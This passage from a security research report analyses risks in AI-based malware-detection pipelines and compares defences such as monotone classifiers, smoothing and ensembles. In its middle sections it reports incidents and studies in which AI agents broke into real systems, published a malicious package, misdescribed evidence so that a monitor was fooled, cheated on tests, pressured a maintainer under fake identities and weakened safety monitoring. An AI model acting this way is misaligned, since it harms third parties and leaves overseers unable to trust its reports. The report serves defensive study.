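A second detector can't protect against a compromised one if both have the same fault. This can happen when they share a base model (a general model that developers train further for particular tasks) or learned from the same poisoned data. Faults can also spread through labels. *MalDICT* reported that antivirus products sometimes copy each other's results. One product's wrong verdict may therefore become another's training label.

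*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a way to calculate the effect for a model that writes code and another that reviews it. Let *b* be the chance that the writer puts a flaw into a given piece of code, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses such a flaw. Both vary from one piece of code to another. If the two models err independently on each piece, the share of code that ends up with an undetected flaw is

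average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to struggle with the same code as the writer. Suppose the two models handle 10,000 functions, 90% of them ordinary and 10% of an unusual kind that was rare in their shared training data:

| Kind of function | Number | Writer adds a flaw | Reviewer misses it | Undetected flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
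| Ordinary | 9,000 | 2% | 10% | 18 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 30% | 70% | 210 |

The writer produces 480 flaws, and the reviewer's average miss rate over all the functions is 16%. Multiplying these figures predicts about 77 undetected flaws, but the table shows 228. The ratio of actual to predicted undetected flaws, which the paper calls *ρ*, is about 3. A value of 1 would mean that the writer's weak spots and the reviewer's were unrelated. Each average rate looks acceptable by itself, so an operator who saw only those rates would not notice the problem.

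Buying the models from different companies may not solve this, because two suppliers can build on the same base model or train on much the same public code. The paper cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. The paper also cites evidence that a model used as a judge tends to favour its own writing. Nobody has yet measured *ρ* across models that write, defend and test the same software, and the paper calls its claim about all three roles a hypothesis.

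Measuring *ρ* would help an operator find shared weaknesses that affect ordinary work, but it could easily miss a shared backdoor. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of malware in testing, and their errors are independent, so 1% gets past both. If both were built from one poisoned base model, and the backdoor survived their later training, every malicious file with the trigger could get past both. The rate measured in testing would still be 1%, because none of the test files contained the trigger.

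It is uncertain whether a backdoor would survive training a model to detect malware. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Hubinger and colleagues found that a model trained to insert exploitable bugs when its input contained a trigger kept doing so after safety training. Malware-detection training changes a model in other ways, so it might weaken the backdoor more or less than safety training did.

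### Carelessness in four hacking exercises

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had to find hidden text on a fictional company's computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The safeguards used in the public products were switched off, as is usual in such tests.

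In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that automatically install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials during the check, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

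This is a documented case of a misaligned model doing harm through a security tool, but the model was outside the tool. It supplied the file, as a malware author would, and the scanner worked as its operator had designed it to. The leak was possible because the scanner held valuable credentials.

Anthropic identified two problems in the models' behaviour. One was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even if that could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, they judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its steps. Part of that gap exists because Anthropic asked the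 fresh copies directly, while the original model often didn't mention whether the system was real. But that doesn't explain the 72% of steps in which the original model wrongly described the evidence as part of a simulation.

In a pipeline, a biased summary like this could do more damage than missing evidence. A later stage that received only the model's account would have read repeatedly that the systems were simulated. Even another copy of the same model would probably have reached a better conclusion from the raw output.

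The model's expressed doubts were also a poor guide to what it did next. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding clearer signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. A pipeline that logged the model's stated uncertainty would have recorded a large change, even though the model's actions stayed almost the same. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by that route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

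The other incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time. That rate fell to 23% after Anthropic added a notice forbidding access and to zero after a direct instruction from the operator. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. A fourth model, which was unreleased, stopped after it identified a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

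These four cases are evidence of carelessness. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It is less sure whether Mythos 5's statements about the simulation were sincere. When asked, the model acknowledged that its actions might cause real harm in 27% of answers if the question described the reply as private, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls the effect small, and its attempts to compare the model's internal activity with the model's statements were inconclusive. It also withdrew part of its first account from July, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

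A monitoring model that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it would occur in ordinary work. The newer models misbehaved only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true.

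### Cheating to pass a test

Reward hacking means satisfying a measure of success without doing the job it is meant to measure. For example, a code-repair model might write a patch that passes the tests but leaves the vulnerability in place. Ding and colleagues' survey includes such patches, but the patches alone do not show whether the model gamed the tests or made a mistake.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark for this behaviour, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

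Because the range is so wide, the choice of model matters a great deal. If three stages each cheated independently on 0.8% of items, at least one would cheat on about 2.4% of them. That share would rise to about 22% if each stage cheated on 8.0% of items, and to about 95% at 62.8%. Rates in a real pipeline would probably be lower, because Gray Swan's scenarios are tests for cheating and most alerts may offer no tempting shortcut.

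The benchmark's definition is also broad, covering both tampering with a scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Most people would call that careless, so the rates are not a pure measure of gaming, and they are even less a measure of deception.

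AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that all five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises. They searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the test software for answers. The rates ran from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model it used to look for cheating may have missed some.

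When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI allows that some of this was genuine misunderstanding of the rules, and does not necessarily mean "cheating" to imply an intent to deceive. Whatever the model's intent, a stage's own report that it followed the rules gives an operator only weak evidence that it did.

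Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, which would probably worry a company more.

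These results also cast doubt on the scores that companies use to choose models. An operator who picked a model for its 41.5% pass rate would get one that solves about a quarter of the tasks. There is a similar gap between a repair tool's nominal fix rate and the fix rate of the whole pipeline, but here the stage itself produced the misleading number.

Cheating may spread from one stage to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The behavior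 also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid did not test a security pipeline, and the comparison fits some designs better than others. Agents that repair code in a shared project can read each other's work and might copy a bad patch, while a malware detector that sees one file at a time has nothing to copy. Where stages share a record, the experiment suggests that a bad output can still do harm after a reviewer has caught it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The calculation above assumes independent 8.0% rates, which could therefore be far too optimistic for stages that see each other's work.

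### An agent that tried to deceive a reviewer

The clearest case of deception comes from AISI's own testing. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 actions in total. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such action in about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the 19 are not independent pieces of evidence.

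In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

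Anthropic found no concealment, but it assessed only its own four incidents, so that finding does not extend to this case. Fake identities and rewritten records are hard to explain as carelessness. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its assigned exercise and that the deception emerged as a by-product.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the misuse filters. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI notes that this error does not fully explain the misbehavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some other runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI cannot yet establish when the agent understood that the people were real. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its deception was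 still deliberate, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model treats people it knows are real.

Another disclosure may belong here. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it. The company had no satisfying explanation for this.

### Whether a misaligned stage has steered a security toolchain

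No public study seems to show a misaligned detector, router or triage assistant leading later stages to a wrong decision. In the incidents above, defenders had not installed the misaligned model in any of these roles, and it did not mislead later stages. Researchers have instructed models to act as saboteurs in experiments, but these measure what a model can do, not what it would do unprompted. The concern is therefore an inference from related cases.

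Two of them come close. Anthropic's monitor accepted another model's account of events, as a later stage in a pipeline might. But Anthropic ran that check on an old transcript, and there is no sign that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to influence a monitor. AISI's agent did set out to influence reviewers, but it submitted its code from outside the project, so the maintainer had no reason to trust it, whereas a stage inside a pipeline usually gets more trust.

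The best argument for taking the concern seriously is that a wrong output does the same harm whatever its cause. If a triage model closes a real alert, the attack continues whether the model misread the logs, skipped some work or meant to hide something. Later stages often can't recover what an earlier one didn't pass on, as the repair pipeline, Gmail's router and the triage assistants show. The inference adds only that a model might sometimes produce such an output for reasons other than honest error, and the cheating tests and AISI's incident make that hard to dismiss.

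Security work is also hard to check. AISI regards successful cheating as especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, such as safety and security research. When a model cheats in a hacking exercise, someone can audit its transcript against a known solution, but nobody may ever learn whether an alert was correctly closed or a file correctly cleared.

However, the misbehaving models were working single-mindedly on the task they had been given. A model with the same disposition that was told to find malware would presumably try too hard to find it, and might break rules or damage systems on the way. That is a real danger, but a different one from letting attacks through. For that, the model would need either a goal of its own, which Anthropic looked for and did not find, or a measure of success that rewards the wrong thing. Such measures are easy to adopt by accident. For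 example, a company that judged a triage assistant by how many alerts it closed would also be rewarding it for closing alerts about real attacks.

The strength of the inference also depends on how much opportunity a stage has to act. Anthropic's runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, with tools and an open internet connection. A classifier that receives one file and returns one label can do almost nothing comparable, and it often has no memory of the previous file. Triage assistants that run searches and repair agents that rewrite code can do much more. The inference is therefore weak for most of the detectors in SLIFER and considerably stronger for the AI agents that companies are now adding to their pipelines.

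Ordinary error may be a larger problem than misalignment, which is a good reason to fix it first. But a high error rate can also hide misalignment. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 missed 91 of 225 attack alerts even with the best of the basic methods. If a model deliberately closed one attack alert in a hundred, it would add about two misses to that total, and an operator would be very unlikely to notice.

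On present evidence, a stage seems more likely to cause trouble by being careless or gaming its measure of success than by deliberately deceiving later stages. Carelessness and gaming have appeared in many models and several independent tests. The evidence that models deceive reviewers without being prompted to comes mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, under conditions that few companies would reproduce.

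Settling the question would require a complete toolchain, a model that nobody had instructed to misbehave, and many trials. It would also require a comparison with the model's ordinary error rate, like the one Allahbakhsh and colleagues require before blaming an attacker for a mistake. If a model did nothing wrong in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In a pipeline that handles 10,000 files a day, that would mean up to about 30 bad verdicts a day, assuming the model behaved the same way in use as in the tests.

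## Which defences for a single detector carry over

Malware researchers have designed most of their defences against an outsider who controls a file that a single detector classifies. A compromised or misaligned stage has more access than that outsider. It may hold the pipeline's secrets, process thousands of files a day and control what the next stage receives. Whether a defence still works against such a stage depends on its assumptions about the attacker.

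### Monotone classifiers

An ordinary detector weighs signs of malice against signs of harmlessness, so an attacker can lower a file's score by adding harmless material. A monotone classifier prevents this because adding material to a file can only raise its score or leave it unchanged.

*x* is a list of a file's features, with 1 for each one present and 0 for each one absent. If *x′* has every feature that *x* has, and perhaps more, a monotone classifier *f* always gives *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*).

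Suppose a detector for phone apps adds up points and flags any app with 3 or more. Sending text messages adds 3 points, hiding the app's icon adds 2 and reading the contact list adds 1. Help pages and a well-known payment library each subtract 2. The monotone version ignores the help pages and the library.

| App | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that sends texts and hides its icon | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
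| The same malware with help pages and the library added | 1, passed | 5, flagged |
| Malware that only sends texts | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Harmless messaging app that sends texts, reads contacts and has help pages and the library | 0, passed | 4, flagged |

The monotone detector still catches the altered malware, but it also flags the harmless messaging app. Raising its threshold to 5 would stop it from flagging that app, but it would then miss the malware that only sends texts. A detector that can't lower an app's score for signs that it is harmless has to raise more false alarms or miss more malware.

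Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this loss of accuracy on more than a million Windows programs. They worked out which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. For example, a malware author can easily make a program open extra files, but can't easily stop it from opening the files it needs. They kept 8 of 13 categories of features, and assumed that the attacker knew the whole model and could make any number of easy changes. The monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware newer than its training data, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Part of that gap probably comes from discarding features rather than from the monotone rule.

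The loss in performance varies a great deal. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone classifiers had an average accuracy of 99% on a small set of PDFs, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary neural network. Even a small drop in accuracy can mean many more false alarms. The network's false positive rate was 0.07%, while the monotone classifiers' rate is reported only as under 2%. On 9,900 harmless attachments, 0.07% would mean about 7 false alarms and 2% would mean 198.

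Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, ran a harder test on Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They used five attacks that add material to an app to evade detection, including one that used full knowledge of each model. None of the attacks evaded a monotone detector. Their average success rates against the other detectors ranged from 61% to 96%.

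Making a detector monotone lowered its F1 by 20% to 65%, depending on the design. The researchers' own design, MalSets, lost the least, falling from 48.1% to 38.4%. The monotone version still scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

When Herzog and colleagues applied the rule only to the last layer of a neural network, F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5%. The attack with full knowledge still succeeded every time, because the earlier layers could let harmless material cancel out malicious material before it reached the last one.

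### What the guarantee rests on

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that a detector is robust if the attacker's changes never lower any feature and the classifier is monotone, meaning its score never falls when features rise. They also proved the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier working on suitably transformed features. The converse doesn't tell a developer how to find a robust detector, because the transformed feature could be the robust detector's own score.

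The condition on features is easy to break because many detectors for Windows programs measure proportions, such as the relative frequency of each byte value, and adding material to a file lowers some of them. On a standard set of such features, a monotone neural network withstood all eight of the researchers' attacks for 71.5% of malicious files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that attackers would find hard to lower. The monotone models now resisted every attack, but they became much worse at telling malware from harmless programs. The monotone network scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with the same 40 features did so 94.6% of the time and still resisted the attacks for 98.5% of files. In this test,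 then, the resistance came mostly from the choice of features. However, the random forest's resistance is not guaranteed, and each attack had only 60 seconds per file.

An assumption about which features are hard to fake can also be wrong. Incer and colleagues let a digital signature from a trusted company count in a program's favour because they assumed malware authors would struggle to get one. But Microsoft describes several kinds of malware with trusted signatures, including the ransomware LockerGoga, and reports that attackers often got the signatures by impersonating legitimate businesses. Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers with a clean record, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures.

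### One monotone stage in a longer chain

Microsoft added monotone models to the cloud service behind its antivirus program in late 2018 and runs them alongside ordinary ones. Microsoft reports that one of its first three monotone models was the only model to block malware on about 200,000 devices a month.

Incer and colleagues tested a similar combination, which flagged a program if either a monotone classifier with a recall of 56% or an ordinary one with a recall of 69% flagged it. It caught 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, close to the 74% that an ordinary classifier could reach alone. An attacker who can only add material to a program might evade detection for the 17% of malware that only the ordinary classifier caught, but not for the 56% that the monotone classifier caught.

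This works because the either-flag rule is also monotone, meaning that an extra flag can never turn a block into a pass. Other ways of combining detectors may lose this guarantee. Microsoft, for example, feeds the results of all its classifiers into another model that makes the decision. An attacker could add harmless material to a file to lower the ordinary classifiers' scores, and therefore the combined score, unless a high score from a monotone classifier is enough to block the file by itself.

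Stages before a monotone scanner can also undo its guarantee. The scanner doesn't help if a router sends the file elsewhere, if the file crashes the analysis and the pipeline lets it through, or if added material pushes the malicious part past a length limit. A pipeline is monotone only if added material cannot make any stage skip, shorten or reroute the file.

Developers can apply the rule to a program's behaviour as well as its contents. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes it for logs of what a program does while it runs, so each new line can raise the malicious score but never lower it. A stage like SLIFER's emulator could then raise an alarm partway through a run, and later harmless activity could not cancel it.

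### Certified smoothing

Smoothing guarantees that changes up to a certain size won't reverse a detector's verdict. The detector judges many partial or randomly altered copies of a file and takes a vote. A larger majority means the guarantee covers larger changes.

In one simple form, the detector splits a file into parts, judges each separately and takes the majority verdict. Suppose it judges 70 of 100 parts malicious and 30 harmless. An attacker who rewrites 19 parts can at most bring the vote to 51 against 49, so the verdict cannot change, but rewriting 21 parts could reverse it.

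Unlike a monotone rule, smoothing can protect against attackers who remove or rewrite malicious material. But Herzog and colleagues note that smoothing certificates cover only edits of a bounded size, and malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. In the example, adding 41 harmless-looking parts would be enough to outvote the 70 malicious ones. Gimenez and colleagues consider such limits unrealistic for malware, and report that smoothing significantly lowered accuracy in earlier work on Windows malware.

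A poisoned model can make certificates useless without making them false. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiments, poisoning removed most proofs on inputs with the trigger. An operator would then see many abstentions, which would take a lot of work to handle but would at least be noticeable.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which means training a detector on altered files, doesn't rely on keeping anything secret from the attacker, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested how well it protects Android detectors against an attacker who knows everything about them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*.

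| Detector | False positive rate | Attack success, up to 10 features changed | Up to 50 features | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.1% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained against one kind of attack | 6.5% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| Trained against a mixture of attacks | 9.6% | 23% | 65% | 97% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 36% | 90% | 95% |

PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second model that checks for signs of tampering. The version in the table treats a file as malicious if either model flags it.

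Training against a mixture of attacks made small changes much less effective but tripled the false positive rate. When attackers had no limit on their changes, all the defences failed almost completely.

Defences can work better against weaker attackers. In Gimenez and colleagues' tests on Windows programs, adversarial training stopped about 95% of attacks without making the detectors less accurate. Those attackers could see only a detector's output, and the training examples seem to have come from the same attack software as the test attacks.

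A detector can also keep learning from altered malware after deployment. Herzog and colleagues simulated an attacker with full knowledge who altered every malicious app, while analysts labelled 400 apps a month and the detectors retrained on them. For the three ordinary detectors that improved most, attack success fell from nearly 100% to between 20% and 26%. Drebin, an old but widely used detector, did not improve and caught no altered malware. MalSets' monotone rule made it less accurate only when there was no attack. Under attack and with retraining, it still had the highest F1, at 38.4% compared with 36.7% for the best ordinary detector.

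### When the attacker knows about the defence

PAD-SMA shows how much a defence can depend on the attacker's ignorance. Only 3.32% of the altered malware got through when the attacker did not know about PAD-SMA's second model, but 94.56% got through when the attacker did. In the first case, the main detector passed every altered file, so the second model provided all of the protection.

Four other defences that used a second model did worse. Attacks succeeded between 61% and 98% of the time when the attacker did not know about that model, and every time when the attacker did.

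A defence can also look strong only because nobody has tried a good enough attack yet. In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 attacks got more than 16.55% of malware past PAD-SMA. Against the detector trained on a mixture of attacks, one established attack succeeded 33% of the time, while Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's new attack succeeded 97% of the time.

The 94.56% may overstate the danger to a real product, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered lists of features without building working apps to match. Herzog and colleagues regard such attacks as only a theoretical upper limit, because an arbitrary list of features may not correspond to any app that runs.

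Inside knowledge also helped attackers against OBELISK's signatures and Gmail's router, though by smaller margins. Monotone detectors are the exception. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, full knowledge of the model did not help attackers who could only add material.

### Ensembles of different detectors

In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested an ensemble of three very different detectors that judge the same file. MalConv, which SLIFER also uses, reads raw bytes. A random forest uses properties of the file, such as its readable text. ssdeep computes a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly, and compares it with those of known files.

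The researchers altered malware to mislead one detector at a time, then tested all three on it. Each entry shows recall before and after the change.

| Detector under attack | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

Starting recall differs between rows because the attack software could not process every file. In each row, recall fell most for the detector under attack, but the random forest also lost ten points on files meant to evade ssdeep.

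The perfect starting scores for ssdeep are artificial, because its database contained the original version of every test file. It would do far worse on malware that nobody had catalogued. The overlap also inflates the scores of any ensemble that includes ssdeep.

Salman and colleagues combined the three detectors on the 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs that the software had processed for all three. Under the either-flag rule, recall stayed above 98% whichever detector the attacker had targeted, but the ensemble flagged 40% of unaltered harmless programs, mostly because of the random forest. A majority vote reduced that to 1%, with a recall of 94%, which fell to 76% on files altered to mislead MalConv.

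An attacker may also want to cause false alarms, perhaps to overload reviewers or get a competitor's program blocked. The either-flag rule makes this easy, although it makes it hard to get a malicious file past the ensemble. When the researchers altered harmless programs to look malicious, with MalConv or the random forest as the target, the rule flagged more than 95% of them.

Attacks transferred poorly between Salman and colleagues' detectors but well between copies of Gmail's router. The router copies had the same design, the same input and similar training data. The detectors had little in common, so a change that misled one often had no effect on what another measured.

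The attackers' aims differed too. Nasr and colleagues prepared files to mislead many substitutes at once. Salman and colleagues targeted a single detector rather than all three together. They argue that evading all three would take so many changes that the file would stand out, which is plausible but needs a direct test.

An operator should therefore look for detectors that examine different evidence, not just buy more detectors. Two language models that read the same extracted text are probably more like two copies of the router than like MalConv and ssdeep.

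### Choosing detectors at random

*Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (Crawford, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposes picking a few detectors at random from a large collection for each scan and blocking a file if any of them flags it. The attacker then can't know in advance which detectors will scan a file.

On VirusTotal, 67 antivirus engines scanned 200 altered malicious files. Based on their verdicts, a random group of five engines would include at least one that flagged a given file 95% of the time, and a random group of ten would do so 99.5% of the time.

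Crawford and colleagues did not build the system, and they had prepared the files against only two research models, neither of which is among VirusTotal's engines. The 99.5% therefore measures how badly attacks on two unrelated models transfer to commercial products. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the attack software they used would normally adapt to each new system it encounters.

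The 99.5% figure is also not evidence that choosing engines at random helps. Using a fixed group of ten would give the same result, averaged over all possible groups. Random choice should matter only against an attacker who tries to adapt to the group, and the experiment had no such attacker.

Drawing a new group for every scan could even help an attacker who sends the same file many times. If each scan has a 0.5% chance of missing the file, a mailing to 1,000 people would reach about five of them. The operator could prevent most of these misses by blocking every copy of a file after the first alarm.

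Crawford and colleagues warn that false alarms would increase but give no rate. If each of ten detectors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and their errors were independent, the chain would flag 9.6% of harmless files, or about 950 out of 9,900 attachments.

### Watching for repeated probing

In many attacks, the attacker submits one version of a file after another until the detector passes it. A defender can look for signs of this, such as a series of similar files from the same source, and then block the sender or stop giving useful answers.

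Microsoft argues that running its models in the cloud lets it notice attackers testing their malware. Attackers used to buy or copy an antivirus product and test against it in private. With a cloud model, they have to skip the tests or run them where Microsoft can watch. The argument is reasonable, but Microsoft gives no figures for how many attackers it has noticed this way or how many it has missed.

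Limiting an attacker's attempts could help a lot. In the least informed attack in Herzog and colleagues' study, the attacker could see only whether the detector had flagged the app. The attacker added material at random up to 100 times and evaded ordinary detectors 62% of the time on average. The attack would presumably succeed less often if the operator allowed only five attempts.

However, an attacker could evade monitoring for probes by spreading the attempts over many accounts, or by practising on substitute models and sending only the final version. Practising on substitutes worked well against Gmail's router but badly against Salman and colleagues' mixed detectors. Watching for probes and using dissimilar detectors therefore support each other, because when attacks built on substitutes fail, the attacker has to test on the real system, where the probes can be noticed.

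### Which defences survive an adversary inside the pipeline

Defences that rely on a secret or on limited queries plausibly fail against an adversary inside the pipeline, while those that rely on a property of the decision rule may survive. The first claim holds up well. An adversary who controls a stage that scrambles its input with a key has access to the key, and one who controls a stage in a random chain may see which other detectors the system has chosen. The adversary also doesn't need to probe, because the stage examines thousands of files in normal operation. If the pipeline sends later verdicts back to that stage, the adversary can learn what gets through without submitting anything unusual. PAD-SMA's collapse suggests that a defence with a hidden stage can fail once an adversary learns about that stage.

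Monotone classifiers are safe from attackers who can add material but not remove it. Most malware authors fit that description fairly well, because a program's malicious parts have to stay in it for it to work. But an earlier stage that prepares the classifier's input can remove material. A compromised summary model could leave out the malicious function, and the classifier would then correctly give the summary a low score. The guarantee holds only if the classifier reads the original file. Smoothing has a similar weakness, because it protects only against changes up to a set size, and an earlier stage that rewrites the whole input can exceed any such limit.

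An attacker may compromise the monotone classifier itself. Herzog and colleagues state that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning, and suggest that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless training samples. Monotonicity should still block backdoors like those of Severi and colleagues, because a monotone classifier can't treat a trigger as a sign of harmlessness, but no one seems to have tested this. An operator could also check a simple monotone model for tampering by confirming that none of its weights is negative. However, an attacker could pass that check by setting every weight to zero, which would stop the model from flagging anything.

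The either-flag rule, which blocks a file if any detector flags it, carries over best because no detector, however faulty, can cancel another's flag. If one of VirusTotal's 67 engines were compromised, a random group of ten would include it about 15% of the time, and the other nine engines would still examine the file. But if the compromised engine flagged everything, it would block about 15% of harmless files. The rule also fails if the other detectors share the fault.

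Adversarial training fits neither side of the rule. It depends on no secret, but it prepares a detector only for changes like those in its training. Training on altered malware doesn't cover a pipeline stage that alters a summary or omits a file. Conformal rejection has a similar weakness, since a compromised stage could report a high *p*-value.

The strongest guarantee also does not fit the stages that most need one. It comes from monotone rules, which suit small classifiers with fixed features. The AI agents that investigate alerts or rewrite code can go wrong in far more ways, but they run on general language models, and added text can shift a language model's verdict in either direction.

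In the table, "measured" means researchers tested the defence against that kind of adversary, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Outsider who controls the file | Compromised model in the chain | Misaligned model in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone classifier | Holds against added material, but not if the attacker can lower features (measured) | Holds if the model can only add to the classifier's input, fails if it can remove material (inferred) | Same as for a compromised model (inferred) |
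| Certified smoothing | Holds up to a fixed size of change (proved), at a cost in accuracy (measured) | Poisoning removed most proofs in tests of a related certificate (measured) | Fails if the model can rewrite the whole input (inferred) |
| Adversarial training | Makes small changes less effective, fails against unlimited ones (measured) | Little protection (inferred) | Little protection (inferred) |
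| Second model that looks for tampering | PAD-SMA let through 3% when the attacker was unaware of it, 95% when aware (measured) | Fails if the compromised model knows of it (inferred) | Fails if the misaligned model knows of it (inferred) |
| Either-flag ensemble | Holds against files aimed at one member (measured), uncertain against files aimed at all (inferred) | Other members can still flag the file unless they share the fault (inferred) | Same as for a compromised model (inferred) |
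| Randomised chain | 99.5% detection of files aimed at other models (calculated from measured verdicts) | Other members still help, but the secrecy is lost if the model sees or makes the selection (inferred) | Same as for a compromised model (inferred) |
| Detection of repeated probing | Probably slows attackers who need many attempts (inferred) | Fails, because the model has no need to probe (inferred) | Fails for the same reason (inferred) |

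## Defences that limit what one stage can do to the next

An operator can also limit the damage that a wrong or deceptive output does to later stages by controlling how the stages connect. Four measures do this by relying on something other than the earlier model's output, such as a stored file or a fixed rule. How well each measure works depends on how reliable that alternative is.

### Reading the original evidence again

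The simplest measure is to give later stages the original file or logs, not just a summary. If a triage assistant writes that an odd login "is consistent with business travel", a second model with access to the records can look for a booking and find none.

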